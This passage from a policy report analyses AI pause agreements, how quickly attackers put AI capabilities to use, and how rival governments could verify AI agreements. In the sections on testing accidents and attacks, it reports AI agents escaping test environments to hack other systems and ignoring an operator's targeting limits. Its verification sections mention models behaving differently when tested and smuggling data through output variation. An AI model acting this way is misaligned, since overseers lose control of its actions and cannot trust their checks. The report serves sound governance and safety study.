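| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

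Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. With it, the chance of catastrophe under the agreement falls from 10% to 6.8%. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months. At month 31.8, the remaining pause becomes too short for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

These dates depend on inputs that Gan chose, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. The model also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms and that monitoring uses resources but reveals no secrets. It fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the pause may last only to month 12.4. The threshold of 32% is low, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Governments that wanted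 better odds would need more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

Two other assumptions matter even more. First, the main example treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would still lose the race to the most advanced AI after the leader restarted, so it would have much less to gain from cheating if only finishing first counted. Second, the example uses milder risks than the scenario it draws on, in which racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. With risks that high, both countries would support the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

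The dates are therefore a poor guide to how long a real pause could last. The direction of the effect is more robust, because more chips speed up a secret program in every version of the model. An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power would postpone the deadline.

The model implies a deadline for adopting AI that helps rivals coordinate. Suppose the countries begin their pause with expensive monitoring and plan to replace it with an AI system that costs half as much. In the main example, the cheaper system can extend the pause by almost 13 months, but only if both countries are using it by month 18.9. If adoption takes 30 months, the agreement may collapse before the system is in use.

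### What one side gains by slowing down alone

A company or country can also try to delay the dangerous capability without waiting for a rival. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a model. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he described the delay as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

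The effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive is probably much smaller, because the company's other research continues during the six weeks without pretraining. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. But the pretraining delay was also meant to improve the security of the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it. If it makes theft harder, it could lengthen some attackers' lags by more than a few days, a benefit not counted in estimates of when capabilities arrive.

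Anthropic has also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland predicts that such a wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

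A complete halt by the leader would provide more time, but in Gan's model the follower overtakes it after 12 months. If the leader spends those months on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. A joint pause can last longer, and at 24 months the chance is 7%. These figures all assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other's program. If it doesn't, the chance is 94% after the leader's 12-month pause and 79% after a 24-month joint pause.

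Whether coordination is necessary therefore depends largely on how much time safety research needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland believes making them that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, one side's restraint can move the deadline a little but cannot replace joint adoption.

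### Three explanations for delay

Rival governments might still have no shared verifier years from now. The tool may not work well enough, or leaders may not want an agreement. Even if the tool works and leaders want an agreement, testing, purchasing and legal approval may take years.

As a rough rule, adoption starts when the tool works or when leaders decide to use it, whichever is later, and then takes as long as the procedures require. In a hypothetical example, the tool works at month 10, leaders decide to use it at month 24, and procedures take 13 months, so coordination begins at month 37. Finishing the tool earlier would save no time. Instant procedures would save 13 months, and an earlier decision could save up to 14. Governments can shorten the delay after a decision by preparing before they make it.

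There is good evidence that capability is part of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and cheaters could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they study need years of research and development. They estimate that one promising approach, a secure processor attached to existing chips, would need less than two years of design and testing before installation could begin.

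Yet some methods need little or no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to implement, though they are unsure how well these would work. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing security cameras if governments let them in. They argue that access can often substitute for missing technology, so political will is especially important.

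Governments adopt AI slowly even when no rival is involved. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) describes the US federal government as falling behind the private sector. This makes long procedural lags plausible, but we can't infer from it whether procedure is what delays a tool that also needs a rival's cooperation.

Observers could distinguish the three explanations by watching what happens to the simple measures. If leaders refuse to let inspectors count chips, even on equal terms, the main obstacle is will. If leaders publicly agree to inspections but the inspectors are still waiting for clearances and legal authority two years later, the main obstacle is adoption time. If inspections begin promptly and the agreement stalls only where it depends on unproven devices, the main obstacle is capability.

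A crisis would provide another test, because it can change leaders' minds overnight without improving any technology. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as signs that severe threats can bring deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. If governments adopted a long-ignored tool within weeks of an AI disaster, that would suggest the earlier delay was due to a lack of will rather than to procedure.

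So far, a lack of will seems to be at least part of the explanation for the United States and China. They have announced a channel for AI incidents and a principle about military AI, but no inspections of each other's data centers. Competition is one likely reason. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They add that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

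A lack of tools can make governments unwilling to reach an agreement. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. A government that refuses inspectors today for that reason might accept a system that revealed only the agreed answers. If both governments accepted such a system soon after their own experts had tried and failed to make it leak, the obstacle would have been fear of exposure, not opposition to an agreement.

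## How fast one attacker can put a capability to use

Attackers have an advantage over slow governments only if they can quickly turn a new AI capability into an attack. Software attacks are the most likely to be fast, because they need little besides a computer and a connected target. They are also the best measured, because security companies have timed them for years.

### Exploitation and repair times

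When a software company learns of a flaw, it usually publishes a description and a fix, called a patch. Customers remain exposed until they install the patch, and attackers can study the description or the patch to work out how to exploit the flaw. Sometimes attackers find a flaw before the company does.

Several firms measure how quickly attackers exploit flaws, but they count from different starting points. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an average time to exploitation of minus seven days for 2025, based on investigations by the security firm Mandiant. The figure is negative because attackers often struck before a patch existed. VulnCheck (2026), which tracks exploited flaws, counts from the day a flaw is published to the first evidence of an attack. The repair times come from Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organizations, reported by CyberScoop.

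| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication of a flaw to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Share of exploited flaws attacked on or before publication day | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to use | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Share of such flaws fully repaired | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) |

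An average of minus seven days and a median of 80 days can both be right, because attackers exploit some flaws long before a patch, which pulls the average down, but are not known to exploit many others until months after publication. A defender who takes 43 days to patch will therefore be in time for many flaws but far too late for the most dangerous ones.

Attackers were already fast before they used AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures.

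The evidence for 2026 is mixed. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Anthropic's program for finding flaws on behalf of defenders had produced more than 23,000 findings, and only one was confirmed to have been used in an attack. But only 126 of the findings had been published in the public catalog of flaws, and attackers may not have known about the rest.

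Google's count is more worrying, with 141 exploited flaws from January to August compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyze published patches than to discover new flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software. After the vendor disclosed it, one group was exploiting it within four days and five more within a week.

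Attackers may no longer need even a patch as a clue to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw when told only roughly what it was about. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately among a few trusted people while they prepare a fix. That practice gives much less protection if attackers can find the flaw from a rumor.

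### Attacks run with AI

Exploitation times measure how long attackers take to exploit a single flaw. The adoption lag also includes the time they need to learn to use AI and build it into their work. After that, an attack can be extremely fast.

On August 31, 2026, a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agents started from an empty workspace, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and broke into their first real victim in less than four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* counts 440 compromised installations in 48 countries.

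The operator of this campaign used a cheap model with downloadable weights, so no company could have stopped the attack by closing an account. The agents were fast, but they ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, so the operator did not fully control them.

Other attackers have reached similar speeds. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal login details. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intruder who attacked an internet provider and compromised three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked the attack to an AI hacking tool.

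In November Google described what it believes was the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. A system run by Russian-speaking hackers watched for patches to popular software, inferred the flaw each one fixed, and attacked automatically. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the victims appear to have included French media, entertainment and education websites. The system left conspicuous traces, which made it easier for defenders to notice than a careful human intruder.

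Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the October patches for the PHP flaws. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) reported that an agent running GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions. Seventeen months later, in September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using its Claude model to do most of the work of hacking into organizations. Google's fully automated case came to light about two and a half years after the experiment.

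If the experiment marks the capability date, the adoption lag was well over a year. But 15 flaws are a small sample, and the 2024 agent was probably too limited to run a real campaign. A later capability date would shorten the lag, as would earlier attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

Public reports suggest that the use of AI in hacking is now spreading quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 5 reported attacks involving AI in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. AI did a substantial part of the work in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The tracker counts only published reports, and some of the increase must reflect greater interest in the subject. That interest explains less of the shift from AI assisting in attacks to AI carrying them out.

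### The weakening of HAWK

AI can also speed up the research that precedes an attack. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message is authentic, and was designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for standardization by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Then one Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, worked on it with the company's Mythos Preview model. Finding, developing and checking an attack took about 60 hours, and running the model cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

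HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Two cryptographers had already shown that a certain kind of extra symmetry in the grid would let an attacker recover a usable key by solving a problem with about half as many dimensions. They had not found a symmetry that worked against HAWK, but the model found one.

This halves HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would have to be twice as large to give the same security. For a small version that the designers had published as a practice target, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The demonstration code takes under four hours on one large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The versions meant for real use are still impractical to break.

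The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Anthropic had told them about it privately in June. The withdrawal was easy for reasons that would not apply to a scheme in wide use. Nobody relied on HAWK, so no bank, browser company or device maker had to replace anything. The review was meant to find weaknesses, and NIST (2026) expected the current round to last about two more years. The ten designers could make the decision themselves, and they had little reason to hesitate because the obvious repairs would have made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

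If the same weakness had been in a scheme that protected millions of devices, finding it might still have taken 60 hours, but replacing the scheme might have taken years. An attacker who kept the weakness secret could have used it throughout that time.

The case is weaker evidence that AI can do what people cannot. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that a human reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, thinks the earlier researchers had done the harder part by finding the right direction. But AI let a non-specialist take the last step with $100,000 and less than three days of running time. That sum is large for a petty criminal but trivial for a government.

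The attack was also easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A second result from the same project, an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, was too large to run in full. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Most problems attackers work on have solutions that are easy to check, since they can try an exploit and see whether it works.

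### Biology and the example of Aum Shinrikyo

A biological attack requires physical work. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan warns that AI tools could help unsophisticated groups develop biological or chemical weapons at an expert level. Whether they can do so in practice depends on whether a beginner with good instructions can carry out the laboratory work.

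Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to work with AI models or with only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of these tasks.

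Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

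So few people finished the core set that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. But access to mid-2025 AI did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a summer, even though they had a working laboratory and no need to hide. Those models were about a year and a half old by December 2026, a long time in this field, and better ones may help more. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who may lack only one or two specialized skills.

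Even an attacker with money and trained scientists can be slow to put a capability to use. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, along with thousands of members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, reconstructs the cult's weapons programs, partly from interviews with former members. The cult began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and released material several times in the following years, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anybody.

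The cult had difficulty partly because it never acquired a suitable strain of anthrax. The work also required tacit skills, which people learn through practice and struggle to write down, such as how to notice that a culture has gone wrong. In addition, the leaders preferred loyal members to outside specialists and kept the work secret, so few people who could have spotted mistakes had the chance.

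The cult's chemical program went faster. It began work on the nerve agent sarin in 1993 and killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it killed more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway. The cult had destroyed its stocks a few months before the subway attack because it feared a police raid, and it prepared the material for that attack in haste. Its adoption lag was therefore more than a year for a chemical weapon, and its biological program had still not succeeded after about five years.

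AI could reduce some of these delays much more than others. An AI acting as a patient expert adviser might have told the cult's scientists what they were doing wrong and made up for the leaders' refusal to consult outsiders. It could not have supplied a dangerous strain or hands-on laboratory skill. Qi Haotian argues in the Brookings collection that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. A group in such a place could have a much shorter lag than Aum did.

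### Government attackers

A government has more money and expertise than a cult, but more people must approve its attack and learn to carry it out. Lawyers, commanders and ministers may all have to consent. The armed forces must connect the new system to existing networks, train units to use it and write doctrine on when and how to fight with it.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such delays with adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). An innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive, particularly when the equipment has no commercial use, or if an organization must change a great deal to adopt it. Organizations change more easily if they define their purpose broadly, spend more on experiments, and are too young to have fixed habits and powerful internal factions.

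Aircraft carriers require both money and new ways of operating, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it too spread unevenly. Older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not take it up, while many newer groups did. The theory therefore predicts that a new criminal gang will adopt AI hacking easily, and that a military will find the organizational changes harder to manage than the cost. It does not predict that small groups will always adopt a capability faster than governments.

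Authorization can take longer than building the weapon, but leaders can shorten it without any improvement in technology. A 2012 directive required several agencies to review major American cyber operations, and often required the president's approval. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with one that let the defense secretary approve more operations directly.

Intelligence agencies may be the quickest part of a government to adopt AI, because they already break into foreign computers every day. In 2025, Anthropic detected spies who, in its judgment, were working for the Chinese state. They used a commercial model, so they did not have to wait for a military procurement program. Otto also mentions a group linked to China that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

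Speed is less useful to spies. Mandiant found in its investigations that criminals increasingly aimed for immediate impact, while sophisticated espionage groups tried to stay hidden. In cases of espionage and of North Korean workers hired under false identities, the intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days. An AI system that breaks in within minutes but leaves obvious traces is poorly suited to espionage.

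### Accidents during testing

AI can cause some harm without an attacker. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Otto, the incident did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking. In September Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

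The idea of an adoption lag fits these cases badly, because nobody decided to use the capability for harm. A developer testing a model's hacking ability may cause harm with no lag at all, before it has released the model or even learned that the model is capable of such an attack.

However, the incidents also suggest that some kinds of AI harm can be prevented without coordination between rivals. Competition may have made the companies less careful, but each chose to run its tests and could have contained them better without anyone else's agreement.

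### Does slow diffusion apply to attackers too?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and adoption by people and organizations. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until their owners had redesigned the buildings and production around them.

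Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about productive uses, but much of their reasoning also applies to harmful ones. Criminal groups have habits, as other organizations do, and a gang that makes good money from stolen passwords has little reason to replace its methods with an unreliable AI agent. Breaking into a computer is also only one stage of a profitable crime. The gang must still find something worth stealing, extract payment, launder the money and avoid arrest. Defenders also gain access to the same models.

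The evidence supports this view. In 197 of the 289 attacks in the public tracker, AI only assisted a human. For the typical exploited flaw, 80 days still passed between publication and a known attack. More than a year passed between the GPT-4 experiment and the first known campaign in which AI did most of the work.

The main reply is that software attacks skip most of the steps that make diffusion slow. A hacker doesn't need a regulator's approval and has no customers to reassure or staff to retrain. Reliability matters less, because an agent that fails against 99 targets and succeeds against one may still be worth running, whereas a hospital could not accept a tool that failed that often. The target is already online, and a system that works once can be copied at almost no cost. The operator of the print-software campaign went from development through testing to first use in an afternoon.

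Even when a capability spreads slowly among criminals in general, the fastest of them may start using it very soon after it becomes available, and the timing of the first attack depends on them.

This reply is convincing for break-ins but less so for mass harm. The 2026 campaigns compromised hundreds of organizations, many of them schools, but these accounts contain no evidence that they killed anyone or disabled a country's essential services. Damage on that scale may require knowledge of particular industrial equipment, long preparation or a way around manual backups. In cybercrime, a lag of hours or days is now realistic for an attacker who already has a working system. Building such a system may take attackers a year or two after models first become capable. The lag for catastrophic cyberattacks is unknown.

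Narayanan and Kapoor's view is much stronger in biology, because an attacker cannot copy a laboratory or fail thousands of times unnoticed. Beginners could still plausibly take years to put a new capability to use, though this is less certain for trained groups using the models of late 2026. Governments probably fall in between. Their spies can adopt a commercial model within months, but their armed forces may need years to build AI into war plans, unless leaders waive the usual steps in a crisis.

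## What rivals must be able to trust in a shared verifier or mediator

A hacker only needs to know that a new AI tool works, but two governments that share a verifier must each also make sure the other hasn't rigged it. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, and their solutions and terms also apply to AI.

### Authentication and certification

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds one. A radiation detector could help, because plutonium gives off gamma rays in a recognizable pattern. But the full pattern would also reveal details of the warhead's design, which the country will not show to a rival.

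Weapons laboratories therefore developed the information barrier. The detector and a simple computer sit inside a closed box. The computer compares the measurement with limits that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. It lights a green lamp if the object passes and a red one if it fails, and nobody sees the measurement itself.

Each side will distrust a box that the other has built. Authentication assures the inspectors that the equipment reports truthfully, for example that the host has not added a hidden switch that turns the lamp green. Certification assures the host that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets, for example through a concealed radio or memory chip.

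A step that satisfies one side can alarm the other. Inspectors would like to take the box home after using it and examine every part, but the host will refuse because the box has just measured a secret object. The host could instead build ten identical boxes and let the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 90% chance that it is among the nine they take apart. If the host has rigged more than one, at least one will always be among the nine. This assumes that the inspectors can recognize tampering.

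Even a device that shows only a red or green light can leak a secret if inspectors can change what it tests. An inspector who could reset the plutonium limit and measure again would halve the range of possible masses each time, narrowing it to about a thousandth of the original after ten measurements. Both sides therefore have to fix the tests, and how often inspectors may run them, before the inspection starts.

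### When proof of compliance endangers security

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often both gain by limiting their weapons, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to a problem with monitoring. An agreement has to make a state's weapons visible enough to show that it is complying, but not so visible that a rival learns how to attack it. For some weapons, no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the states prefer to pay for the arms race. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

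In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the argument to AI using a later paper by Vaynman and Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also worse for technologies used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, because close inspection reveals more. AI in general has both features, so Katzke and Futerman consider arms control for all AI unlikely to succeed.

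They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They expect its development to require very large data centers that differ visibly from ordinary ones, and states could keep these separate from their military computers. They concede that verifying the ban would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

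Research is harder to detect than large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. To rule out work on that scale, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, and most of what they saw would be outside their remit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a related difficulty, that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A government can produce records to show that it ran a particular safety test, but it has no single record to show that it did not train a forbidden model somewhere else.

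### Six ways to check a data center

Baker and colleagues restrict the problem to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. To show that a country is obeying rules on such work, inspectors must establish four things:

- the declared work really took place as described;
- the declared work obeys the rules;
- the known data centers did no other large jobs;
- the country has no hidden data centers.

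A cheater will choose whichever of these is easiest to get around. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centers, they would catch about 30% of careful cheaters.

The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose could each, if fully developed, cover all four points.

| Layer | How it works | Preparation | How a cheater might get around it |
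|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips sign records of their own work | Extensive; may mean replacing chips | Exploit flaws in the chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Extensive; the best versions need redesigned hardware | Use links without taps, or encrypt the data |
| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use and other signals with the declared work | Extensive; may need millions of devices | Hide small jobs within the margin of error |
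| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Little | Use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Little | Choose people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Little | Keep the project small and well guarded |

Authentication is especially hard for the first layer, because the chips that do the work also report on it. A government may distrust the company that designed a rival's chips or the factory that made them, and it can rarely repair a flaw in a finished chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technologies in 2024. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips would cost $120 billion.

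Separate devices avoid the worst of this. Both sides can agree on one simple, open design, watch the devices being made, scan every one and take a random sample apart, much as with the warhead boxes. The host can also limit how much data each device sends out. These checks would take a lot of work, and several of the necessary measurements and tests do not exist yet.

Baker and colleagues suggest analyzing the data from these devices in a protected computing facility where each side controls the part it most needs to trust. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the result. The host controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so it can trust that its secrets stay inside.

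The layers that rely on people work best when a violation needs many participants. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. The same staff could also expose attempts to tamper with chips or sensors. But a violator can pick a small group of loyal employees, and as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

### Fingerprints of a data center's traffic

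A network tap at the edge of a data center can also record what goes in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a tap that gives the inspecting side only fingerprints, or hashes, of the data. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can recover the contents from the code.

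1. **Capture.** All traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through the device.
2. **Scrubbing.** Each packet of data carries technical labels, some of which the sender can choose freely and could use to smuggle out a message. The device overwrites these with random numbers. The two sides generate the numbers together by each committing to a secret number, revealing it and combining the two, so neither can control the result.
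3. **Retiming.** The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a code.
4. **Fingerprinting.** A processor that the inspecting side trusts computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspectors over an optical fiber. A passive splitter in the fiber gives the host a copy of the same light, so the host can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
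5. **Storage.** The host keeps the original data, which the inspectors have not seen.
6. **Challenge.** Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The host sends the matching data to a protected facility, where computers check it against the hashes and rerun the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.

The host cannot invent a different history at the last step, because it would need false data with the same hashes. The inspectors can check a random sample of the records rather than all of them. If a share f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. For example, if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks find a false record about 96% of the time.

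Both kinds of trust come from how the parts are arranged. Each side supplies the processors it depends on, and each can monitor the other side's processors through splitters that contain no electronics to tamper with. This matters because no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, according to a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite.

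Nobody has built and tested the full device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device works only if the data center has no other way to communicate, so inspectors would also have to watch the building for hidden cables and radio signals. The tap makes it hard to get results out but does not stop a secret job from running inside.

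The largest leak would be through the AI's answers. Rerunning a model can produce slightly different text, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits of hidden capacity per token, the unit of text that a model produces. A data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Models that give identical results on every rerun would largely prevent this, and developers have recently made progress on them.

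### An AI as the inspector

The AI auditor that Forethought describes would add another authentication problem. Baker and colleagues compare it with fixed software tests and human auditors. Fixed tests are easier to examine in advance, but their designers have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up on a suspicion, but they remember what they see. If it becomes capable and reliable enough, an AI auditor could follow up and then lose its memory of the host's secrets.

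Inspectors can take apart a lamp and a detector and can copy an AI model's files, but they cannot yet tell from those files how the model will behave in every case. Scher discusses AI that would review a developer's code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would need to know that the right review happened every time, that the developer could not trick the reviewing model, and that the model was not sabotaging the process. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test. Dong therefore wants continuous verification rather than a one-time government certificate.

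Governments could at first give an AI auditor a narrow job, such as looking for suspicious records and passing them to a fixed test that both sides had approved. A mistake by the AI would then waste time or let a violation go unnoticed, but it could not by itself convict anybody or release a secret.

### Physical access and joint research

Scher and Thiergart found that physical access can often replace technical mechanisms, most of which are still years away. Under one of their proposals, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but would have only a slow link to the outside. The link would carry enough data to answer users' questions but not enough for the group to join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the equipment and keep watching it, but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing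 technology.

Giving inspectors access shortens the wait for technology but worsens the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, since inspectors may notice more than the agreement requires. How much worse it gets depends on what they see. Data center locations are less sensitive than the models inside, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A government might therefore accept visits to count chips years before it let anyone examine what the chips were doing.

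Rivals are more likely to accept equipment that they helped design. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, set out three complementary approaches to US-China verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Visits and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, reruns of declared work under proof, and taps or secure chips under infrastructure. The group also discusses how the two countries could conduct verification research that both would trust.

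Their paper begins with the task of turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. An engineer can measure whether "this data center ran only these approved models," but not whether "AI must remain safe" has been met. The choice of claims affects which tools to build because, as Amodo notes, some tools work for several rules and others for only one.

Dong explains that joint design matters politically because China sees tests based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks offers the United States little reassurance. Joint design takes longer at the start, but a verifier that one country completes alone may have to be redesigned if the other refuses to certify it.

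### Whether a mediator is neutral

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested whether it helps people in the same country agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a public question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statements. Members then wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised statement.

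Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the UK population. But the preference was modest, and the human mediators were not professional diplomats.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a later use of similar methods in a violent conflict. The process involved about 138 people between April and July 2024 and produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. This is better evidence that such methods can work between hostile groups, but the participants already worked for peace and could not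 make commitments for any government.

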